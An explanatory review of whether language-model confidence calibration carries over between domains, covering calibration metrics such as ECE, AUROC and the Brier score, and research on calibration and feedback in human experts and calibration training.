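# Whether AI model calibration transfers across domains with different feedback

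## What calibration and feedback structure mean

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. A well-calibrated language model that answers a hundred questions at 80% confidence should get about eighty of them right. People can then use its confidence to decide what to do, such as acting on an answer given at 95% but looking up one given at 60%. But calibration is measured on one set of questions and users usually ask others, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be on case law.

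Developers publish little information about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results.

Confidence cutoffs chosen on one question set have worked poorly on another, even when the two sets are similar. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a model answer only when its confidence clears a cutoff, chosen to keep errors under a limit. With a cutoff set on ARC, a multiple-choice reasoning test, a Llama model answered 69.5% of ARC questions. With a cutoff set on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, it answered only 28.8% of them, and Qwen and Gemma models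 answered none. The MMLU cutoff was too strict for ARC, but if a model is overconfident in the new domain, a transferred cutoff would let wrong answers through instead.

Psychologists studied the same question earlier in human experts, and linked accurate confidence to how regular a domain is and what feedback experts get in it. Applying this idea to language models requires carefully defined terms, starting with the measures of calibration.

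### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a forecaster's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidences matters, so subtracting ten points from all of them leaves AUROC unchanged.

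The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, answers are grouped into bins of similar confidence. ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its mean confidence is lower.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions. It gives 95% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 85% to the other five, one of which is right. Of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16, the two are tied in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, so the forecaster ranks its answers fairly well. But it is poorly calibrated. Answers given at 95% are right 80% of the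 time, a gap of 15 points, and answers given at 85% are right 20% of the time, a gap of 65. ECE is the average of the two gaps, 40 points, all of it overconfidence.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The table compares this forecaster with two alternatives on the same ten answers.

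| Confidence on the two groups of five | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.3825 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Stating 50% every time gives perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. It still beats the original forecaster on the Brier score. ECE alone is easy to game. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

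### What the Brier score rewards

The Brier score resists that kind of gaming because, on average, honesty minimises it. Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the probability the forecaster states. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% raises their expected penalty by 0.04 per answer.

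Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score as strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. They warn that some intuitively appealing scores lack this property. One example is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. If the event has probability q, the expected score is q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. A forecaster therefore does best under this score by claiming certainty about anything likelier than not. So a training reward's effect on a model's confidence depends partly on whether the reward is proper.

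The Brier score also splits into parts, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Group the answers by stated probability. Let n be the number of answers in a group, p the probability stated for them and o the share that were right, and let N be the total number of answers and ō the overall share right. Then

Brier score = Σ(n/N)(p − o)² − Σ(n/N)(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

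The first sum is calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability even though smaller values are better. The second sum, resolution, measures discrimination. It grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right, and it is subtracted, so a larger value improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate and equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. For the ten answers, the score is 0.2225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.3825. This is worse than the score from answering 50% every time because the calibration error is larger than the resolution.

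Calibration error and resolution can change separately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. One group practised with a classifier that displayed cautious probabilities. When they later worked alone, their calibration error had dropped from about 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose slightly, but not credibly more than in the groups shown less cautious probabilities, so they had mostly learned to give less extreme estimates.

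Reliability is also easier to repair than resolution. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction after the fact can in principle always fix reliability, but can never improve resolution. In the ten-answer example, the repair is to replace 95% with 80% and 85% with 20%. But working out those replacements requires graded answers from the same domain, and a user who has just moved to a new domain may have none.

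Comparing any of these scores across domains can be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. ECE has a version of the same problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers the simplest case, in which a model gives every answer the same confidence and its ECE is the distance between that confidence and its accuracy. The paper reports a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE across 40 comparisons between models. The same arithmetic applies to one model in two domains. A model that states 90% confidence on everything is 5 points off where it gets 85% right and 40 points off where it gets 50% right. The larger error matters to the user, but it comes from the difference in difficulty, since the model's confidence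 is the same in both domains.

### Three sources of a model's confidence

All these measures need a confidence number, which researchers can get from a language model in at least three ways. Stated confidence is a probability the model writes in its answer. Token probability comes from inside the model, which generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. Answer consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

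Token probability and stated confidence don't measure the same thing, and token probability can change with the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets, held the answers fixed, and changed only the text that came before them. After the bare question, the answers had a mean token probability of 0.149 and an average AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, the same answers had a mean of 0.732 and an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it looked better or worse than token probability depending on the preceding text. That text also changed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

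It is also unclear whether answer consistency is a better signal of correctness than stated confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares consistency with other signals on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model. On 50 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, consistency had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. With so few questions, the difference could easily be noise. On 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model produced a readable stated confidence for only three. A finding that "confidence" does or does not transfer is hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures the researchers used.

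### Feedback structure and regularity

Feedback structure is how soon, how clearly and how completely a domain shows whether a judgment was right. Feedback can be slow, unclear or incomplete independently. A forecast about politics in twenty years gets slow feedback. The standard example of unclear feedback is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He examined patients' tongues by touch, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. His feedback was prompt, and it confirmed his prediction every time. A personnel manager gets incomplete feedback when she sees how the people she hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes both the physician and the manager.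 It calls an environment "kind" when what a person learns from matches what they must later judge, and "wicked" when it doesn't.

Regularity is a separate property that describes how well the cues available in a domain predict its outcomes. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call it validity. A regular domain can still involve a lot of chance. They count poker as highly valid because skilled players reliably find the better bets, even though many of those bets lose.

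Crossing the two properties gives four cases:

- **Regular, good feedback:** chess. Positions contain usable patterns, and a bad move usually gets punished within the game.
- **Regular, poor feedback:** hiring with a test that does predict performance, when nobody follows up the people who failed it.
- **Irregular, good feedback:** picking individual stocks over short periods. The price is public the next day, but Kahneman and Klein argue that public information can hardly predict it, since the price would already reflect anything useful.
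- **Irregular, poor feedback:** long-range political forecasting, where the outcomes come late and the cues are close to worthless.

Some psychologists would object to the third case. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. They are right that a stock-picker learns little about which cues to use. But she learns quickly and unambiguously how often her picks go up, which is all she needs to correct her confidence.

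The main reason to treat regularity and feedback separately is that regularity limits resolution but not calibration. Nobody can separate winners from losers without cues that predict them, but a forecaster without such cues can still be calibrated. For example, a person who gives every stock a 50% chance of beating the median stock is perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts don't help anyone choose between stocks. Feedback gives forecasters a record they can use to adjust their probabilities. In an irregular domain, a forecaster who has had good feedback should therefore have low confidence, while one who hasn't is likely to be overconfident.

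### When errors in two domains cancel

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions in each of two domains, and gets 950 right in the first and 650 in the second. Across both domains it gets 1,600 of 2,000 right, or 80%, so the pooled calibration error is zero. Yet the model is underconfident by 15 points in the first domain and overconfident by 15 in the second. Anyone who trains or tests it on the pooled figure alone will miss both errors, no matter how fast and accurate the grading is.

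The Brier score does reflect the loss. The pooled score is 0.16, but it would have been 0.1375 if the model had stated 95% in the easier domain and 65% in the harder one. The difference of 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared, appears in the pooled decomposition as missing resolution rather than as calibration error.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger with questions about US state capitals and requests for citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within each group as well as overall. For every group and every confidence level p, about a fraction p of the group's answers given that confidence should be right. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which addresses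 fairness. A lender who assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying is calibrated on that community, but is unfair to the members who would certainly have repaid.

Requiring calibration within every conceivable group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require it only for groups that are large enough and that an algorithm could identify from the available data. For language models, someone has to choose the groups. Detommaso and colleagues formed theirs by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

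The cancelling example also shows the effect of distribution shift, which is a difference between the questions a model was trained or tuned on and those it now receives. If 80% of next month's questions come from the harder domain, accuracy falls to 71% and the model, though unchanged, is overconfident by 9 points. Hogarth and colleagues give a human example in which a personnel manager keeps trusting a hiring test, unaware that the local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest applicants have stopped coming.

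A model calibrated within each of two domains stays calibrated however the two are mixed. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in each domain, they are also right 80% of the time in any mixture. The model may not be calibrated in a third domain. Methods that guarantee calibration generally assume that new questions resemble the old ones, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own guarantee doesn't hold when they don't. One variant of its method had a low ECE on familiar data, but when it was moved between sets of mathematics problems, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve on.

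## Which human experts are well calibrated, and what feedback they had

Most people are overconfident in most of the tasks psychologists have studied. According to Larrick and Feiler, predictions that people make with 90% confidence are typically correct about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters, bridge players and people who bet on horses do much better, while physicians, lawyers and political experts have generally done badly. Feedback may explain the difference, since the well-calibrated groups learn their results quickly, but the professions also differ in other ways, and some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation.

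### Weather forecasters and bridge players

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Rain forecasting is good for learning calibration because forecasters find out within about a day whether it rained at a given place in a given period, and they repeat the task daily for years.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. The best-known figure from this work, which Larrick and Feiler cite, is that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In the experiment in Murphy and Winkler's (1974) *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, forecasters gave a range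 for the maximum or minimum temperature and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it.

These forecasters had more information than the daily weather. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a survey of the Weather Service in which 689 of 1,015 questionnaires were returned. The paper mentions that forecast offices routinely received probabilities calculated by statistical methods, so some of the forecasters' good calibration may have come from this guidance. It also cites a 1967 memorandum on how to improve rain forecasts with a "verification printout", a record of how past forecasts had turned out.

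The survey also found that forecasters were somewhat confused about probability forecasts, and Murphy and Winkler recommended training them in probability and statistics. About half said they were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret a forecast. Some of these forecasters moved their probabilities towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the long-run average for the time of year. These opposite shifts could partly cancel when forecasts are pooled, so individual forecasters may have been less well calibrated than the service as a whole.

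Bridge players get their results even faster. Before the cards are played, one pair commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and a few minutes later the players know whether it succeeded. The hidden cards leave a lot to chance, but the odds of different deals never change. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1987 study by Gideon Keren in which experienced players were almost perfectly calibrated.

They report the same of experienced horse bettors. Races also end within minutes, but the displayed odds give bettors another advantage because they combine the judgments of everyone else who has bet. Someone who converts those odds into probabilities should be fairly well calibrated without having learned anything from past races. Like the statistical guidance in weather offices, the odds make it hard to tell how much of an expert's calibration comes from the expert's own feedback.

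### Physicians, lawyers and political experts

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients with possible pneumonia had it. But the physicians were sensitive to differences in how informative each symptom's presence or absence was, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. Their failure therefore seems to have been more in calibration than in discrimination, since they had some sense of which patients were likelier to be ill but stated probabilities that were too high for the group.

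Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland and colleagues also later found that practitioners often overestimated the probability of several conditions after seeing test results. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* lists pneumonia and breast cancer among the conditions at risk of overdiagnosis.

A physician who orders a chest X-ray gets a fairly prompt and clear answer, but only about that patient. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more likely. Most also seemed to use a probability cutoff, treating patients above it as ill and those below it as healthy. The cutoffs differed a lot between physicians. A physician who works this way needs to know which side of the cutoff a patient is on. If 40% and 80% fall on the same side, the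 difference may never affect the treatment, so ordinary practice gives the physician little reason to correct an inaccurate estimate.

Lawyers also get incomplete feedback, and they get it later. A verdict may come years after a lawyer first forms a view of the case, and a settlement ends the case without showing what a court would have decided. In a 2010 study, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues compared American lawyers' predictions with the results of their cases. The lawyers were overconfident about reaching the goals they had set, and more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated.

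Political experts often wait longest for feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts in a project that ran for almost 20 years. On each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Kahneman and Klein recount that the experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts were also overconfident, which a lack of good cues doesn't explain by itself.

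| Experts | When they learned the outcome | What the feedback left out | Regularity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Within about a day | Very little | High | Close to perfect |
| Bridge players | Within minutes | Very little | High, with a lot of chance | Close to perfect |
| Physicians judging pneumonia | Soon after an X-ray | Patients they didn't X-ray | Fairly high | Probabilities too high |
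| Lawyers | Months or years later | What a court would have decided in settled cases | Varies by case | Overconfident |
| Political experts | Often years later | Clear outcomes, comparable past cases | Very low at long range | Overconfident |

### Which features of a task matter

James Shanteau drew up a longer list of professions in 1992, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. He found expertise in several professions, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The tasks in the first group tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and the people doing them had plenty of experience. Shanteau also thought it helped if the thing being judged stayed the same while the expert examined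 it. For example, soil stays the same during an examination, but a psychiatric patient may change.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. An auditor might judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It matters for calibration because a professional can get good feedback on one task and then feel equally confident about another. For example, a financial analyst may learn quickly whether short-term judgments about a company were right, then feel just as confident about long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

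Kahneman and Klein argue that skill requires a regular environment and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn its cues. They don't think an expert's confidence can substitute for checking these conditions. A judgment tends to feel certain when the evidence for it is consistent, even if that evidence is weak and repetitive. For example, three pieces of gossip from the same source might agree but together provide no more evidence than one.

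Klein was more optimistic about the experts he had studied. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refused to give judgments outside their own field. A structural engineer, for example, would recommend another engineer who knew the material better. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people appreciate the limits of their expertise when their profession has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If so, good feedback might teach experts both how confident to be and where their confidence stops being reliable. But this rests on Klein's observations of experts at work, and refusing a question is different from giving a calibrated answer to it.

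Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked environments is similar, but researchers don't always agree on which environments are which. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in *Expertise*, lists firefighting as a wicked environment, where feedback is late or only weakly related to competence. Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting fairly regular and cite experienced fire commanders as a leading example of skilled intuition. Both descriptions could be right about different judgments, so the labels help predict calibration only when they are applied to a particular judgment. For example, a commander finds out within minutes whether a floor collapses, but may never find out whether a different plan would have saved more of the building.

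### When people see outcomes only for the cases they select

The most precise of these theories covers situations where a person's judgment determines which outcomes they get to see. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 model of this in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. The model combines the accuracy of the person's judgment with how often cases turn out well overall, what share of cases the person accepts, and whether accepting a case changes its outcome. In this model, people with poor judgment could learn to be overconfident and stay that way under a wide range of conditions.

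Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company and 700 of them would do well. The manager hires 100 on the basis of an interview that predicts nothing, so about 70 of her hires do well, the same proportion as among all the applicants. She rejects the other 900 as unsuitable, although 630 of them would have done well. So she is right about 70 of the people she hired and 270 of the people she rejected, or 34% of all the applicants. But she only finds out how the hires perform, and among them she is right 70% of the time.

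Now suppose she gives her new hires extra training, which rescues 10 of the 30 who would have failed. Their success rate rises to 80%, but the interview is still worthless. If the interview had some value, hiring fewer people would also improve her record. The top tenth of applicants might succeed 80% of the time and the top half only 74%. A manager who fills fewer posts would then look like a better judge than one who uses the same interview to fill more.

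Selective feedback exaggerates skill the most when the general success rate is high. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants would do well, about 80 of her 100 hires would fail without the training, and she would soon notice that something was wrong.

A manager can spend her whole career well calibrated on the people she hires and badly calibrated on the people she rejects. With the training included, a manager who says that each hire has an 80% chance of doing well is perfectly calibrated on her hires. If she is also 80% sure that each person she rejects would fail, she is right only 30% of the time and overconfident by 50 points. She would discover the error only if the company started hiring people like those she used to reject.

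In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski studied physicians who used chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. The physicians preferred signs associated with pneumonia in the cases their X-rays had revealed. These signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs associated with all the pneumonia cases, including those the physicians had missed. This is good evidence that incomplete feedback affected which signs the physicians relied on, though it comes from a single clinic.

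Selective feedback could also help explain why physicians' probabilities were too high. Suppose a physician sees 1,000 patients with coughs and X-rays the 100 who look most ill. If 30 of them have pneumonia, the physician sees that 30% of X-rayed patients have it. Among the other 900, perhaps 18 have it, or 2%. A physician who applied the 30% figure to them would overestimate their risk by a factor of fifteen. Another possible explanation is that cautious physicians state high probabilities to justify X-rays, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

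Experts don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students start from the results of thousands of past studies. But pooled knowledge can have the same gap. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how research on diagnosed patients shapes doctors' understanding of a disease, which shapes whom they diagnose. If doctors tend to miss patients with unusual symptoms, the research will include few of them, and later doctors will learn from it that those symptoms are unusual.

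Feedback can also leave out part of an outcome. A shop owner who stocks 100 coats each month and sells out knows only that demand was at least 100. If demand in four months was 80, 100, 120 and 140, it averaged 110, but sales averaged only 95. In experiments that Larrick and Feiler describe, people in this position underestimated demand, even with training in the principles of supply management and incentives to be accurate. Their feedback was immediate and exact, but it was biased, and more of it would not have removed the bias.

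### Improving skill and improving calibration

Most of these theories are about skill. Shanteau's lists, for instance, sort professions by how well people perform rather than how well they know their own accuracy. Learning to be skilled takes different information from learning to be calibrated. A forecaster has to learn which cues matter to become more skilled, by comparing outcomes when a cue is present with outcomes when it is absent. She only needs to count how often her 90% forecasts come true to become better calibrated, as in the stock-picking example.

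That count takes time to become informative. Suppose a forecaster's 90% forecasts are right 70% of the time, and the outcomes are independent. Over ten forecasts, she has a 15% chance of getting nine or more right, which would hide her overconfidence. Over a hundred, she should expect about 70 right, give or take 5, which is clearly below 90. A weather forecaster could collect a hundred outcomes in less than a year, but someone forecasting what governments will do over the next decade might never collect that many.

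The same arithmetic may limit weather forecasters. Kahneman and Klein note that they are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Feedback on hail is clear and comes as promptly as feedback on rain, but most places get little hail, so forecasters have few chances to learn its signs or to check how often their confident forecasts of it are right.

People also tend to remember how often something happened without remembering how often it didn't. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that the number of times something happened is easier to remember than its probability is to work out, because the probability requires both counts. A commentator may remember six successful predictions without remembering whether there were eight attempts or thirty. This is one reason to think that a written record, like the Weather Service's printout, improves calibration more than experience alone does.

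Outcome feedback can reduce skill. When chance plays a large role, a good rule will often give a wrong answer, and people who change their rule after each bad result become less consistent. Consistency is valuable when the cues are weak, and according to Kahneman and Klein, it accounts for much of the advantage that simple statistical formulas have over human judges. The same bad results could still improve calibration if the forecaster lowered her confidence instead of changing the rule.

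But feedback doesn't always change how confident people feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school later sent back figures showing that the assessments were almost useless for predicting performance. The feedback was clear, but it was a statistic about the whole group, and he felt as sure as before that he understood each new candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity". His recollection is only an anecdote, but it suggests that feedback has to address people's confidence in individual cases.

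Merely expecting feedback may also improve calibration. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people held inflated views of their own performance when they expected no feedback, and more modest ones when they expected immediate and accurate feedback. Weather forecasters could therefore be well calibrated partly because they know everyone will see tomorrow's weather. But caring about the result isn't enough. Einhorn and Hogarth report that larger payoffs did not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

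### Calibrated forecasters in irregular domains

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They also expected overconfidence in such domains, because some people will be right by luck and mistake it for skill. Results from later forecasting tournaments fit their theory poorly. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) studied a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years and found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with slight overconfidence remaining. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, describe the best of these "superforecasters" as people whose judgments agree unusually well with what happens.

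Watson calls skilled political forecasters an especially worrying counterexample to the usual account of expertise, because they are skilled even though they can't practise on repeated versions of the same event. Watson attributes their skill to reasoning slowly about what is unusual in each case, starting from base rates, updating their probabilities regularly and looking for different points of view. If this is right, people can learn habits that keep their confidence reasonable even where they can't learn reliable cues.

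The tournament doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary, because its questions had definite answers and closing dates, and forecasters received scores. Ordinary political commentary has none of these features. The questions also covered shorter periods than many of Tetlock's, which probably made them more predictable, and the forecasters were volunteers interested in forecasting. The results fit the view that people can be calibrated in a fairly irregular domain if the feedback is good, but they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of more predictable questions and interested volunteers.

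Kahneman and Klein admit that it isn't always easy to tell how regular an environment is. In the political case, they inferred irregularity from the experts' failure, so using that irregularity to explain the failure is circular. To test their theory properly, someone has to rate a domain's regularity and feedback before looking at how well its experts do.

Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts as experts who judged poorly despite ample opportunity to learn which players succeeded. The scouts neglected important statistics and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Scouts see less of the players they turn down, so selective feedback might explain part of this failure. But anyone could look up the records of players on other teams, which suggests that experts can also ignore good feedback.

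### Differences other than feedback

In 2002, Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin compared the calibration of several professions and drew attention to base rates and the difficulty of the questions. A difference in either could make one profession look better calibrated than another even if both had the same feedback.

Suppose a warning sign is five times as likely to appear when an event is coming as when it isn't. Seeing the sign raises the event's probability to 83% if the event happens half the time, but only to 21% if it happens 5% of the time. Someone who ignored the base rate and said 83% in both cases would be calibrated on the common event but 62 points too high on the rare one. Pneumonia is rare among patients with coughs, so a physician could look far more overconfident than a weather forecaster even if both ignored the base rate in the same way.

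Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians they studied appeared to use base rates correctly, so this explanation does not fully account for the best-known example of medical overconfidence. It may still hold for other professions and conditions.

Weather forecasters and physicians also differ in how much they practice stating probabilities. Forecasters publish percentages as part of their job. Physicians mostly decide whether to test or treat, and may rarely write down a number unless a researcher asks for one. Any difference in their calibration could therefore come from this practice, from forecasters' more complete feedback, or from both. The field studies can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the experts to their professions or chose what feedback they would get.

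## Whether people carry calibration from one task to another

People who become better calibrated on one task often improve on similar tasks, but usually by less, and on some new tasks they don't improve at all. Much of what carries over seems to be a habit of stating lower confidence, which helps only where a person would otherwise be overconfident. Most of the evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers choose what feedback people receive. This avoids the main problem with comparing weather forecasters and physicians.

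### Training on general knowledge

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of practice at stating probabilities. In each session, participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each choice was to be right. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, report that the feedback for each person was a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, along with measures such as their Brier score and overconfidence, followed by a five- to ten-minute discussion of the results.

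Calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. One summary of 200 answers is enough to show someone that their "90%" should be "75%", but it doesn't teach them much history or geography. Stone and Opel note that the training had no effect on discrimination.

In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) found that the improvement carried over modestly to several tasks they describe as similar to the trained one, and not at all to two dissimilar tasks. They suggest that people didn't improve on the dissimilar tasks because they didn't spontaneously connect them with what they had learned. They also cite a 1961 study by Adams and Adams, who trained people on a series of tasks and found a smaller improvement on a separate,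 untrained one.

About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. These people had little to gain, which lowered the average improvement. The two experiments also trained only 24 people in total.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the 24 between three months and a year after their training. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) describes the retest, which had 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. They compared the trained group with 12 untrained people and with 8 researchers and assistants, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence.

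| Group | Right answers | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Researchers | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

Calibration error here is the first term of the Brier score decomposition, so smaller is better. By this measure, the effect of the training lasted. Trained people claimed to be certain less than half as often as untrained people, and when they did, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for untrained people.

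The last column shows that the trained group's confidence was no more sensitive to question difficulty than the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half and a hard half, then divided the rise in a person's confidence from the hard half to the easy half by the rise in accuracy. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a person who states the same confidence on both halves scores 0. On average, accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy half, so at a ratio of 0.30 confidence would rise by only about 7 points.

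Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group might just have been lucky. The retest was about as hard as the last round of training, in which the group got 67% right. The researchers estimated from the results that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right, compared with 78% for untrained people.

By a rough projection from these figures, the training would make the average error worse on any test where people got more than about 70% right. On questions that people get right half the time, untrained people would be overconfident by about 18 points and trained people by 9. On questions that people get right 90% of the time, untrained people would be underconfident by 8 points and trained people by 19.

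Kelly and Mandel report a similar result in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities before and after a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours. In one format, the analysts judged statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

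The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true-or-false questions, they got about 80% right and were underconfident before the course, and even more so after it. If the course had taught them to judge their own accuracy, their confidence on these questions should have risen. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly made them less confident. They add that the course would have looked highly effective if they had used only the range questions.

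Analysts who improved more in one format didn't improve more in the other. The correlation was −0.06 for calibration error and −0.10 for overconfidence. But each test had only 20 questions per format, so noise could hide a real relationship. Someone who gets 80% right on average will often score 70% or 90% on 20 questions. The study also had no untrained group for comparison. The course materials emphasized overconfidence, so a course that gave equal attention to underconfidence might work better.

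The same doubt applies to older methods. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest that with the few procedures that reduced overconfidence, people may have learned which way to move their numbers without getting better at judging how much they knew.

### Which kind of feedback works

With outcome feedback, people learn whether each answer was right. Performance feedback summarises a set of answers, for example by showing that the answers someone gave with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with three types of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions, and got feedback before each of the last three.

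Feedback about calibration improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence, but it didn't improve discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Stone and Opel found that people who got feedback about their discrimination didn't improve on any measure. This makes sense, because learning that your discrimination is poor doesn't tell you which answers to doubt.

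Outcome feedback alone can improve calibration in some tasks. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) gave people different kinds of feedback on their stock price forecasts. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that got only simple outcomes, though that group's forecasting skill didn't improve. One would expect this in a domain with clear outcomes and few useful cues. But Kelly and Mandel cite a 1987 study by Arkes and colleagues in which outcome feedback turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

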